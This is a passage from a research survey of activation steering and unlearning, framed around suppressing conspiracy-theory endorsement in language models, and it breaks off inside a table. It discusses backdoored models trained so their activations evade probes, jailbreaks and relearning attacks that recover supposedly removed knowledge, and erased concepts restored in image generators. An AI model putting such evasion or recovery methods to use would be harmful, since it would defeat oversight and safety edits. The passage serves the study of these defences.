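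One steering direction came from a probe built from six questions in the Anthropic post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which is about detecting backdoored models. Pushing along that direction worked no better than pushing along random ones. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

A probe could detect a behaviour without giving any control over it. Suppose a backdoored model computes two internal numbers when the trigger appears in its input. Later layers use the first number to change the answer, and nothing uses the second. A probe can detect the trigger from either number, and will rely mainly on the second if it is less noisy. Subtracting the probe's direction then mainly changes the second number, which has no effect on the answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a theorem about an extreme case of this, in which directions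 carry information without affecting the output.

If a conspiracy vector partly captured how the model recognises such text, as Shah and colleagues' harmfulness directions did, subtracting it could make the model worse at detecting conspiracy theories without making it less likely to endorse them. Random vectors are an essential control here too, because without them Harabor and colleagues could easily have mistaken general disruption for partial success.

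A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger, and it doesn't have to be a fixed word or phrase. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* uses prompts rewritten in aggressive Gen Z slang as one of its triggers. It also describes backdoored models trained so that their activations on the triggering prompts match those of a clean model, which would leave very little for a probe to detect.

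A developer trying to suppress conspiracy thinking is in a better position because they know what the unwanted text looks like and can collect examples. They still don't know every prompt that will trigger it.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. This makes sense, since the model only has to pick one letter to answer a multiple-choice question, whereas a written answer takes hundreds of tokens, and an early mistake can affect every token after it. Shah and colleagues' evidence that subtracting a harmfulness direction does little damage came from a multiple-choice test, so it may understate the damage.

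### Models that correct themselves while steered

Even a vector that works at the start of an answer may stop working before the end. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain how to do various things while adding a sparse-autoencoder feature for an unrelated subject at every token. They set each feature's strength so that a model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

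In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. The model began to discuss standing, sitting and lying down. Although the steering stayed on throughout, the model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, apart from a stray reference to Snell's law from optics. The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

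Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. About half of the restarts improved the answer, which gives a recovery rate of 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered less than 1% of the time. None of 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. Recovery doesn't depend on autoencoder features, since steering with vectors built by contrasting Wikipedia texts gave a similar rate of 3.6%.

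To identify which parts of the model were involved in recovery, McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features of similar activity gave 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original rate. On 20 new questions, where the model recovered 5% of the time, zeroing the 26 features cut recoveries by 30–45%. The features evidently contribute to recovery, but most recoveries happen without them. Only about half were more active during off-topic text, so calling them an off-topic detector would be an overstatement.

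Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the model restart its answer, so it need not detect the changes to its activations. In another control, the researchers had an *unsteered* copy of the model continue the openings of steered, off-topic answers. The copy restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in the matching comparison, and about 95% of the copy's restarts succeeded. Steering therefore makes restarts both rarer and less successful.

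Having relevant text to continue from accounts for about half of the improvement after the restart. Steered answers with no helpful text before them scored 8.7 for relevance. When the researchers supplied a relevant opening as long as the text after a typical correction, the steered continuation scored 30.4. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. Selection may account for some of the rest, because the 447 answers in this comparison came from episodes in which the model had recovered.

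A prompt telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction was less effective. The model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed the same.

McKenzie and colleagues only added irrelevant concepts, so their figures don't apply directly to suppression. If a user asks whether the moon landings happened and steering makes the model less conspiratorial, the answer is still on topic, so the model has nothing to correct. The risk that the model undoes the steering is greater when the prompt asks for the suppressed concept. For example, a user might request a long speech by a moon-landing denier and tell the model to start again whenever it slips out of character. If steering made the speech reasonable,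 the model might treat that as breaking character and return to the conspiracy theory.

A model can also recover without visibly restarting its answer. McKenzie and colleagues contrast their finding with the "Hydra effect", which McGrath and colleagues described in 2023. When researchers disable one layer of a model, later layers can compensate for the loss. This may matter more for suppression than explicit corrections do, since later layers might replace what ablating a conspiracy vector removes. The judge in the steering experiment counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed this kind of recovery.

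### Are larger models harder to steer?

Llama 3.3 70B was the largest of the five models, but McKenzie and colleagues can't say that its size caused the recoveries, because the models also differ in design and training. They do cite a 2025 paper by Ali and colleagues, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, which found that steering becomes less effective as models grow.

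A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes a small experiment that supports the same conclusion. The author asked Gemma 3 models of different sizes what type of bird a caracara is, and tried to steer them to say "owl" instead of the correct answer, "falcon". The steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in a sentence about caracaras. At each steering strength, the author recorded how often the answer contained "owl" and how well the model did on five simple programming questions.

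Smaller models could give the wrong answer, "owl", while still programming tolerably well. The larger ones became incoherent before they said "owl", so no steering strength worked. The author tried two more questions on the three smallest models, and the usable range of strengths was again narrower for larger models.

Commenters objected that this was about the crudest form of steering. One recommended steering at more layers and asking more varied questions. Another suggested that larger models may have more complicated representations, so that moving their activations in a straight line produces values that never normally occur. In that case, better vectors might solve the problem. A third had tested a different steering method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear decline with size.

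The author agreed that better methods deserve a proper test, and thought that making a model state a specific falsehood was probably harder than most steering. The author suspected this was because larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers. Shone and Dunlap's work gives this some support, since they found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But the author was more worried by the difference between small and large models than by the overall difficulty, because a safety measure that needs a new steering method for each generation of models isn't dependable.

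*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), the preprint of the *Science* paper, reached the opposite conclusion, stating in its abstract that "newer, larger models are more steerable". But that ordering depends on the method. With the attention-based labels that Davarmanesh and colleagues introduced, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 94.8%, while the two 70-billion-parameter models scored 84.3% and 85.9%, even with three times as much training data.

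Davarmanesh and colleagues' settings also contain a hint that the usable range is narrower in larger models. They generally chose coefficients running from the weakest that changed an answer to the strongest, at which answers became incomplete or incoherent. These are the ranges they used with the attention-based labels:

| Model | Weakest | Strongest | Strongest ÷ weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
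| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.58 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6 | 9.5 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15 | 21 | 1.40 |

In both families, the larger models have the narrower range. This is weak evidence, because the researchers were choosing settings for a benchmark, not measuring the range carefully. If the pattern holds, though, it would help reconcile the two sides. A narrow range does little to lower a model's score on a benchmark that uses its best coefficient, but it would cause much more trouble for a developer who uses one fixed strength.

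The tasks also differ. Most of the 512 concepts are characters, moods or fears, which a model can adopt without contradicting anything it learned in training, whereas the caracara experiment required a model to contradict a fact. Suppressing endorsement of conspiracy theories would usually push a model towards what it learned, since models are trained on a great deal of text about the moon landings, for example, and mostly describe them correctly. Suppression in large models is therefore probably easier than the caracara result suggests.

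McKenzie and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to suppression than either of these, even though it uses irrelevant concepts, because it tests whether steering lasts through a whole answer. The benchmark can't show this because its sample questions limit answers to 20 words, which leaves hardly any room to recover. A recovery rate of 3.8% would make little difference to a benchmark of added concepts, but it could be a serious failure rate for a filter meant to keep conspiracy theories out of a chatbot's answers.

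None of these experiments used a model close to the current frontier, and Llama 3.3 dates from 2024. A useful test on a large model would be to request long conspiratorial speeches, subtract the vector throughout, and grade the last few paragraphs separately from the first.

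## Tests of whether a concept is removed or only hidden

If a concept returns while researchers are still subtracting its vector, the model obviously still has it. An edit that appears to work is harder to judge, because the model may have lost the concept or may just not be showing it in the test. Researchers have five main ways to find out, listed here roughly from the weakest to the strictest:

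1. asking about the concept in different ways
2. comparing what the model says about itself with what it does
3. training probes on the layers after the edit
4. searching for inputs that bring the concept back
5. training the edited model a little more and measuring how quickly the concept returns

Ordinary steering doesn't delete a concept, because switching it off restores the original model. Evidence about deletion has to come from methods that edit weights. Most of that work concerns facts, well-known subjects or, in image generators, objects, so its findings may not apply to a habit such as conspiracy thinking.

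### Asking in different ways

Whether a model seems to have forgotten something can depend on the format of the question. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tried to remove 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, cannabis and World War II, from two models. They wrote each test question in both open-ended and multiple-choice form.

CRISP, one of the methods tested, trains a model to suppress the autoencoder features linked to a concept. It reduced Llama 3.1 8B's ability to produce correct answers more than its ability to recognise them. Accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 67.1% to 4.8%, which on its own would suggest near-total removal. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where guessing would score 25%, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 36.9%. The model therefore kept about 7% of its open-ended accuracy and 20% of its above-chance multiple-choice accuracy.

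A model steered away from conspiracy thinking might never suggest a secret plot itself, but still pick that explanation when a user offers it as one of four options. Suslik and colleagues also warn that their method wouldn't suppress a concept that a user raises in a language other than English, because it edits English tokens.

### What a model says about itself and what it does

A model's answers about its beliefs on a conspiracy questionnaire may be a poor guide to its behaviour. The best evidence comes from a study of risk-taking, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), which steered four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the effects on behaviour and self-description separately.

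The behavioural tests were two gambling tasks that psychologists use with people. The player chooses how many cards to turn over in one task and how many times to pump up a balloon in the other. Each extra card or pump increases both the reward and the risk of a loss. The models also described themselves by filling in a general personality questionnaire and another about their willingness to do specific risky things.

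The researchers built steering vectors with nine methods and steered the models in both directions along each one. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test met that threshold.

| What the vector was built from | Changed behaviour | Changed self-description |
|---|---|---|
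| Descriptions of risk-takers or their personalities | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a task | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a task | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Steering a model with a description of a thrill-seeker made it describe itself as one on questionnaires, but didn't make it turn over more cards in a card task. Steering vectors built from the model's own choices had a very large effect on its behaviour but little effect on its questionnaire answers.

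Much of the effect that the vectors built from instructions had on behaviour came from cues other than risk, so these vectors are a weaker exception than they appear. An instruction such as "flip as many cards as possible" is partly about risk and partly about large numbers. When the researchers removed components for quantities, task wording and similar cues, only 32% of the effect remained, which was indistinguishable from the effect of random vectors.

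The vectors that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-description, so the researchers could combine them freely. Adding one of each with matching signs moved behaviour and self-description in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the sign of the self-description vector, the models reported more risk while taking less, or the reverse, in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

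These results cover one trait, fairly small models and single decisions. The gap may also be narrower for conspiracy thinking, because much of the unwanted behaviour is what the model says. A model that fully agrees that secret groups control world events is already making a claim of the kind a developer wants to prevent.

Still, rating agreement with a statement is different from advising a user. An edit might lower a model's agreement that unconnected events are often the work of plotters to the human average, yet the model might still tell a worried user that three burglaries on their street must be coordinated, or polish a conspiratorial article without objecting. This is a particular concern for the conspiracy vector in the *Science* paper. If its training prompts told the model to play a conspiracy theorist, it most resembles the vectors built from descriptions, which changed questionnaire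 answers but not choices.

The opposite mistake is also possible. An edit could improve a model's behaviour without changing its questionnaire scores, and a developer who relied on the scores would discard the edit. A conspiracy questionnaire is therefore worth including, but it shouldn't by itself determine whether to keep an edit. One behavioural task isn't enough either, because the vectors built from a model's choices in one gambling task kept only 7% of their effect in the other. Similarly, a vector that stops a model from polishing conspiratorial articles may do nothing in conversation.

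### Probes after the edit

Probes read activations directly, so they don't rely on the model's description of itself. If a probe detects the concept after the edit, that is good evidence that the information is still there. Failure to detect it is much weaker evidence that the information is gone, partly because linear probes can miss concepts stored in nonlinear ways.

Probes can fail to detect knowledge that a model still has. RMU, a common unlearning method, trains a model until text about the unwanted subject produces activations close to a random vector. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes do badly on RMU-edited models, yet jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions) can still extract the supposedly removed knowledge. RMU probably scrambles the activations for text that resembles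 its training data but leaves most of the knowledge in the weights, where a sufficiently unusual prompt can still reach it.

Researchers should probe a steered model after the last steered layer, on the tokens of its answer, because later layers may rebuild what the edit removed.

### Searching for an input that brings the concept back

Jailbreaks can reveal a hidden concept, but nobody can try them all, so a failed search never proves that the concept is gone. A failed search is more convincing when a program conducts it, and researchers have taken automated search furthest with image generators.

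Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of erasing a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three art styles. Their most effective search for the erased concepts was textual inversion, which invents a new word and adjusts the numbers that represent it until the model produces the wanted image, without changing the model's weights. A classifier then judged whether the concept was recognisable.

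| Erasure method | Concept recognised, ordinary prompt | Concept recognised, after search | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-X | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-U | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All seven methods seem to work with ordinary prompts. The search shows that UCE and ESD-X mostly cut the link between the concept's name and the model's remaining ability to produce it. Lu and colleagues call this avoidance, and contrast it with destruction, where the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept by any route. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the concept, came closest to destruction but also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

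This kind of search uses example pictures, so it could teach the model the concept instead of finding it. The result for gradient ascent suggests that examples alone don't bring back a concept the model has lost. But the gradient ascent model was worse at drawing everything, so it isn't an ideal control.

Some edits that resisted textual inversion failed other tests. When the researchers covered part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, the model edited with a task vector filled in a recognisable version. In another test, the original model ran the first 10 of the 50 steps of making an image and the edited model ran the rest. The STEREO model then produced the erased concept 21.2% of the time, although it had never done so from an ordinary prompt. An edit can therefore pass one of the five tests and still fail an easier one.

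The handover test would be easy to adapt to text. The unedited model could write the first paragraph of an article arguing that the moon landings were staged, and the edited model could continue it. Since language models tend to continue whatever text they are given, researchers should also measure how readily the edited model continues articles making false claims that the edit didn't target.

### Relearning in language models

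Relearning tests change the weights, so they are more likely to teach the concept again. Deeb and Roger addressed this by using facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They tried to remove a set of facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 doesn't help the model guess the year of a different event, so if the held-out facts return, they must still have been in the weights after the removal.

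The main tests used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. After each of three unlearning methods, including RMU, retraining restored at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached with the same retraining. This is a very poor result for methods meant to remove information, although the figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived because it includes lucky guesses. For example, if the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be 52.8%, which keeps about four fifths of its advantage over the 25% expected from guessing.

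The more recent results are mixed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same design on Llama 3.1 8B, with questions about hacking.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU, with changes aimed at minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
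| MLP Breaking with gradient filtering | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with both additions | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The standard methods did no better than in 2024, but the best combination cut the model's score from 32.6 points above guessing to 6.6. It lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by only 0.4 points.

The explanation that Xiao and colleagues offer concerns the directions in which activations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation between texts, followed by a long tail of minor ones. They found that unlearning mostly changes activations along the dominant directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of those changes. In a simplified mathematical model, the share recovered along direction *k* is roughly

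1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. If c σₖ² T is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining recovers 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it recovers 3%.

This would explain why knowledge comes back so fast. Both additions in the table are meant to keep changes away from the dominant directions. But the one Xiao and colleagues propose, used alone, lowered RMU's score after retraining by less than one point. Most of the improvement came from an earlier technique that filters the dominant directions out of each training update, or from using the two together.

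Good scores before retraining do little to predict scores afterwards. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that far outperformed seven others when a language model judged how well the edited models had forgotten, but its scores still fell after a single pass of training on the forgotten material. The test should have been fairly easy, because it used invented authors whom the model had learned about in extra training, and Deeb and Roger found that such information tends to look easier to remove than knowledge from the original training. However, the retraining used the forgotten material itself, so part of the drop presumably came from new learning.

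A small recovery can also be misleading, because the edit may have had no effect or may have damaged the model so badly that it can no longer learn. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) therefore also measures how much an edit changed the model outside its target, to distinguish real resistance to relearning from collapse. In its tests, modest retraining raised accuracy by 27 percentage points after RMU and by 30 after a variant, Adaptive-RMU.

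*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how retraining on harmless text that doesn't overlap with the removed material can revive it, and identifies shared syntax as the hidden cause. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a graded series of tests for this kind of recovery: hints in the prompt, then retraining on the same kind of data, then retraining on different but related data. The last test matters most to a developer who releases a model's weights, because customers will fine-tune the model on their own documents without intending to restore conspiracy theories.

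### Knowledge left in the token embeddings

Suslik and colleagues found that most removal methods overlook the token embeddings. These methods edit the multi-layer perceptrons, where models seem to store much of their factual knowledge. But the embeddings of "Hogwarts" and "wand" already share a component. If an edit removes Harry Potter from the perceptrons only, this component still enters the first layer whenever the words appear, and after a little retraining the later layers can use it again.

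Their method, EMBER, removes the shared component. It takes the tokens from 300 sentences about the concept and 300 about other things, then approximates each token's embedding as a sum of common directions:

e ≈ y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + yₖzₖ

Here the *z*s are directions and the *y*s show how much of each a token contains. The method allows each direction to appear in only 1% of the tokens, which pushes the directions towards specific subjects. It keeps directions that are at least twice as strong in tokens found only in the concept sentences as in tokens found only in the other sentences. A language model then checks that these directions match the concept. EMBER subtracts them from the embeddings of the concept's tokens, often removing more of a direction than the token contains. On Llama, this changed at most 174 embeddings for any one concept, about 0.14% of the vocabulary.

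For the relearning test, the researchers trained each edited model on paragraphs about the concept that didn't contain the answers to the test questions. These are the average multiple-choice scores for Llama across the 18 concepts:

| Edit | After the edit | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | – |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
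| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

The two RMU rows are the most informative because the edited models had equally low accuracy before relearning, but the one with edited embeddings regained only about half as much. On the smaller Gemma 2 model, EMBER reduced accuracy after relearning from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP.

EMBER does more than cause general damage to the embeddings. When the researchers added random noise of a similar size to the same tokens in Llama, the model still answered 76.9% of the questions, compared with 45.8% after EMBER by itself. The edit could also be quite precise. A Gemma model that no longer recognised Harry Potter still answered correctly when asked about Prince Harry.

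The last row matters most for steering. SNMF finds directions for the concept in each layer's perceptron and builds their ablation into its weights. A developer could ablate a conspiracy vector in much the same way. In a repeat with five concepts, SNMF without EMBER left Llama with 45.0% accuracy, which rose to 54.2% after relearning, while RMU went from 23.0% to 67.9%. SNMF therefore removed less at first, but less of what it removed came back after relearning. That is encouraging for weight edits based on concept vectors, although SNMF ablates many directions per concept, often at more than full strength. When combined with EMBER, it also lowered accuracy on neighbouring subjects from 92.4% to 76.4%.

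The lesson about embeddings probably applies to only part of conspiracy thinking. The embedding of "chemtrail" contains some information about the theory, so deleting that knowledge would require changing the embedding. But a token has the same embedding in a rant as in a rebuttal, so the embedding can't represent whether the writer believes the theory. Endorsement has to arise in later layers, and editing the embeddings would mainly remove knowledge the model needs to rebut the theory.

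### Why unrelated training can bring a concept back

In a large model, it is hard to see what retraining does to the weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied networks small enough to read directly. Each had two layers and learned to recognise a logical formula made of several clauses, each a condition such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". The researchers treated each clause as a concept because they could see in the weights which units detected it.

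Researchers erased one clause from a network in three ways. Gradient ascent trained the network to fail on the clause. The task-vector method trained a copy to detect the clause better, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Distillation trained a fresh network to imitate the old one on everything else. The researchers then trained each resulting network for up to 60 passes over data that didn't involve the clause, and counted the clause as recovered when the network again detected 80% of cases.

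| Erasure method | Recovered after training on other clauses | Median passes to relearn from the clause itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% of networks | 7 |
| Task vector | 83% of networks | 10 |
| Distillation | None | 17 |

The difference arose because gradient ascent and the task-vector method left the weights encoding the clause pointing in almost exactly their original direction. These methods had therefore made only a small adjustment that stopped the network from detecting the clause, whereas the distilled network had learned new weights with no resemblance to the old ones.

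Further training could reverse a small weight change by chance. To test this, Kodama and colleagues measured how closely the change during retraining aligned with the change during erasure, on a scale where 1 means both lie along the same line. For a clause with four inputs, random changes would average about 0.42. After erasure with the task-vector method, the erased clause scored between 0.97 and 1.00, whatever data was used for retraining. Retraining therefore seems to move the weights back along the path of the erasure.

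It is less clear why the missing clause recovers. The researchers hypothesize that the clauses partly share features, so restoring those features for the remaining clauses also restores the missing one. The alignment figure is slightly weaker evidence for this than it looks. The four inputs in a clause play the same role, so almost any training that affects the clause might raise or lower all four weights together, and either change would make the figure high. It is an open question whether large language models recover in the same way, but if they do, that would help explain why harmless text can revive forgotten content.

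The distilled network had never learned the clause, so its 17 passes are the baseline for judging the other two relearning times.

### Relearning in image generators

Image generators show the same pattern, often more strongly. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion and then briefly fine-tuned the model. Before erasure, a classifier recognised the objects in 74.88% of images. An erasure method called ESD reduced this to 0.48%, but reversing the erasure procedure for about 200 training steps raised it to 76.68%. Another method, UCE, reduced the figure to 11.24%. Fine-tuning then raised it to 48.80%, or to 58.25% with DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model new subjects from a few pictures. In a timed example with one object, a cassette player, every recovery took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card.

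This shows that the edits are easy to undo, which may be all that someone releasing a model needs to know. It is weaker evidence that the concepts had survived in the model, because DreamBooth is designed to teach a model subjects it has never seen, and Liu and Zhang didn't run the same training on a model without the objects.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, avoid that objection by fine-tuning on something unrelated to the erased concept. They erased guns from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned it with DreamBooth on four pictures of a dog. The success rate for producing a gun rose from 0.02 to 0.24 when the erasure method was ESD, but only from 0.08 to 0.10 when it was UCE. Unrelated training therefore does not always restore an erased concept.

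One erasure method leaves 30 attention heads unchanged. Attention heads are the separate units that make up an attention layer, and these 30 change least when people fine-tune the model for other purposes. The idea is that later training tends to restore such heads, undoing any edits made to them. The success rate rose from 0 to 0.06 with the heads protected, compared with a rise from 0 to 0.34 without protection.

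However, protecting 30 random heads worked just as well on this measure, with a rise from 0.02 to 0.04. The chosen heads did better only against a stronger attack that optimises the prompt. The experiment therefore supports limiting which parts of a model an edit can change, but it supports the stable-heads explanation less strongly. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that neither their method nor others of its kind can guarantee protection against someone who trains the model on guns.

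The percentages from image generators may not carry over to language models. UCE and ESD-X edit only the layers through which the text prompt guides the image, so the rest of the network can still draw the object when given a new word for it. A language model has no comparable division between understanding a request and carrying it out. The image studies also cover objects, styles and nudity, which a classifier can recognise fairly reliably. Lu and colleagues leave abstract ideas such as violence for later work, and conspiracy thinking is even more abstract. But Deeb and Roger found that in language models, too, edits that look complete often aren't.

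### A test protocol for a conspiracy edit

No published experiment has applied these tests to a model edited to suppress or remove conspiracy-theory thinking. Such an experiment should target the model's endorsement of conspiracy theories in its own voice, and start from cases where the unedited model endorses them.

| Test | What to measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | Endorsement in open answers, multiple choice and several languages | The same edit along random vectors |
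| Conduct | Explanations of case files, some with a real plot and some without; rewriting of conspiratorial articles | Questionnaire scores from the same model |
| Probes | Detection of endorsement, and separately of the topic, after the last edited layer | Probes on the unedited model |
| Search | Success of optimised prompts, and of articles that the unedited model began | The same searches for false claims that the edit didn't target |
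| Relearning | Training examples needed before endorsement returns | A model that never had the habit |

The case files test whether an edit makes a model reject real conspiracies along with imagined ones. The probes should still detect the topic after the edit.

Only the first four tests apply to an ordinary steering vector, and passing all of them would show strong suppression. The relearning test applies once a developer has built the edit into the weights.

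Deeb and Roger's design doesn't transfer directly to this last test because it relies on facts that don't imply each other, whereas a mindset links belief in one theory to belief in others. When Corso and colleagues gave models a few conspiracy beliefs in a prompt, the models also agreed more with quite different theories. If researchers trained an edited model to endorse the chemtrail theory and it then also claimed the moon landing was faked, the old habit might have returned, or the model might have generalised from the new examples.

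To settle whether an edit removed a habit or only hid it, researchers need to compare the edited model with one that never had the habit. They could train a small model on filtered text, as Shilov and colleagues did for biology, but conspiratorial reasoning would be much harder to filter out. Or they could take a model that rarely endorses conspiracy theories, train a copy until it often does, edit the copy, and compare it with the original. This needs far fewer resources, but habits from extra training may be unusually easy to remove, as Deeb and Roger found for facts. An edit that failed this second test would almost certainly fail on a habit from the original training, but one that passed would still need to be tested against a model trained on filtered text.

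Suppose the comparison model needs 1,000 conspiratorial examples before it endorses theories outside its training set. If the edited model needs 150, the edit only hid the habit. If it needs about 1,000, within the margin of error, the edit would count as deletion, provided that three other conditions hold. The result should be similar when the retraining data are related but not conspiratorial, or are ordinary text. The edited model should learn other new opinions at normal speed, which rules out general damage. It should also still be able to explain what the theories say and why they are wrong.

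A result of 5,000 examples would not be better evidence of removal, because it would suggest that the edit had made the model resistant to this kind of training. That resistance could be useful, but it is different from having no habit to restore.

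## What happens to related concepts

An edit could pass all of these tests and still be a mistake if subtracting a conspiracy vector also makes a model less likely to acknowledge well-documented scandals, or shifts the political slant of its answers. In 2024, Anthropic found similar side effects when it steered features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. Some of the features also changed biases other than the ones their labels described.

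Nobody appears to have measured how subtracting a conspiracy vector affects related concepts. The evidence comes from vectors for other concepts, including mathematical ideas, hallucination and consciousness. It shows fairly clearly that editing one concept also affects related ones, and it suggests several ways this happens.

### How an edit spreads

The simplest reason that steering one concept affects others is that their vectors overlap. Pushing along one vector changes the reading on any other vector that isn't at right angles to it, and related concepts tend to overlap more than unrelated ones. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026), which examines a model of sleep recordings, reports an average cosine similarity of 0.20 for pairs of concepts from the same group and 0.04 for pairs from different groups. Some pairs were much closer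 than average. The vectors for slow brain waves and deep sleep had a similarity of 0.90, so editing one would be almost the same as editing the other.

A steering vector can also combine several concepts because they occur together in its training text. Conspiracy posts tend to be distrustful, political and dramatic, so a vector computed from the difference between them and ordinary text includes all three traits. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) explains that if learned vectors are mixtures of the true concept directions, each one can change every concept in its mixture. Separating the concepts requires pairs of texts that differ in one concept at a time.

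Steering along one vector can change the reading on another in later layers, even if both vectors are clean and at right angles. Suppose *v* is the conspiracy vector, *w* is a vector for distrust of officials, and *v·w* = 0. Suppose also that a later layer adds half of the reading on *v* to the reading on *w*, because the two concepts tend to occur together in ordinary text. Subtracting 4 along *v* leaves the reading on *w* unchanged at the edited layer but lowers it by 2 after the later layer, so measurements at the edited layer would miss the effect.

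Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found that steering a feature that responds to only one concept can still change others. They generated sentences with four known properties: active or passive voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most sparse-autoencoder features responded to only one of these. But when they steered the best feature for each property in two small models, probes on the final layer showed that other properties changed too. The researchers measured selectivity by dividing the size of the intended change by the total size of the unintended ones. The average ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the autoencoder and the model, so the unintended changes were typically larger in total. They steered strongly, at five times each feature's highest normal value, which may have made the side effects worse.

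In this experiment, the side effects of steering were similar whether the properties were nearly unrelated or strongly correlated in the autoencoders' training text, so cleaner training data may not be enough to isolate conspiracy thinking. Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, unlike the vectors that Hewitt trained, which interacted. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the features occupy separate parts of the activation space. This doesn't quite follow, because overlapping vectors would also have additive effects if the later layers were roughly linear. Either way, testing features for interactions can't replace measuring how suppressing conspiracy thinking affects other concepts.

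Finally, an edit can push activations outside the range that later layers received in training, and training doesn't determine how those layers respond to such inputs. The best measurements come from image generators. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Cassano and colleagues of published methods that erase a concept by multiplying its autoencoder features by a negative number. At the median multiplier, between 44.7% and 100% of the edited activations had lengths outside the normal range. A judge model found visible defects in 43% to 61% of the resulting images, compared with 1% or 2% for the unedited generators. Weaker multipliers left some of the concept in place.

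### Subtracting a parent concept

Mathematics is convenient for studying side effects because its concepts have exact relations. For example, "rectangle" is a parent of "square" because every square is a rectangle. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) tested twelve such pairs on two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model was steered along the parent's vector while it continued texts about the child. Gangloff then ran each finished text through the unsteered model and measured the change in its readings on 136 concepts.

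At moderate strengths, subtraction lowered the parent concept. In the smaller model, the parent's name fell from 0.51 to 0.33 occurrences per hundred words at the highest useful strength, where the text had already begun to deteriorate. But the child concept also fell, by an amount that depended on how Gangloff had built the vector. This table shows the change in the average reading, in standard deviations, when the subtracted vector was 36% as long as a typical activation.

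| Model | What the parent's texts were compared with | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
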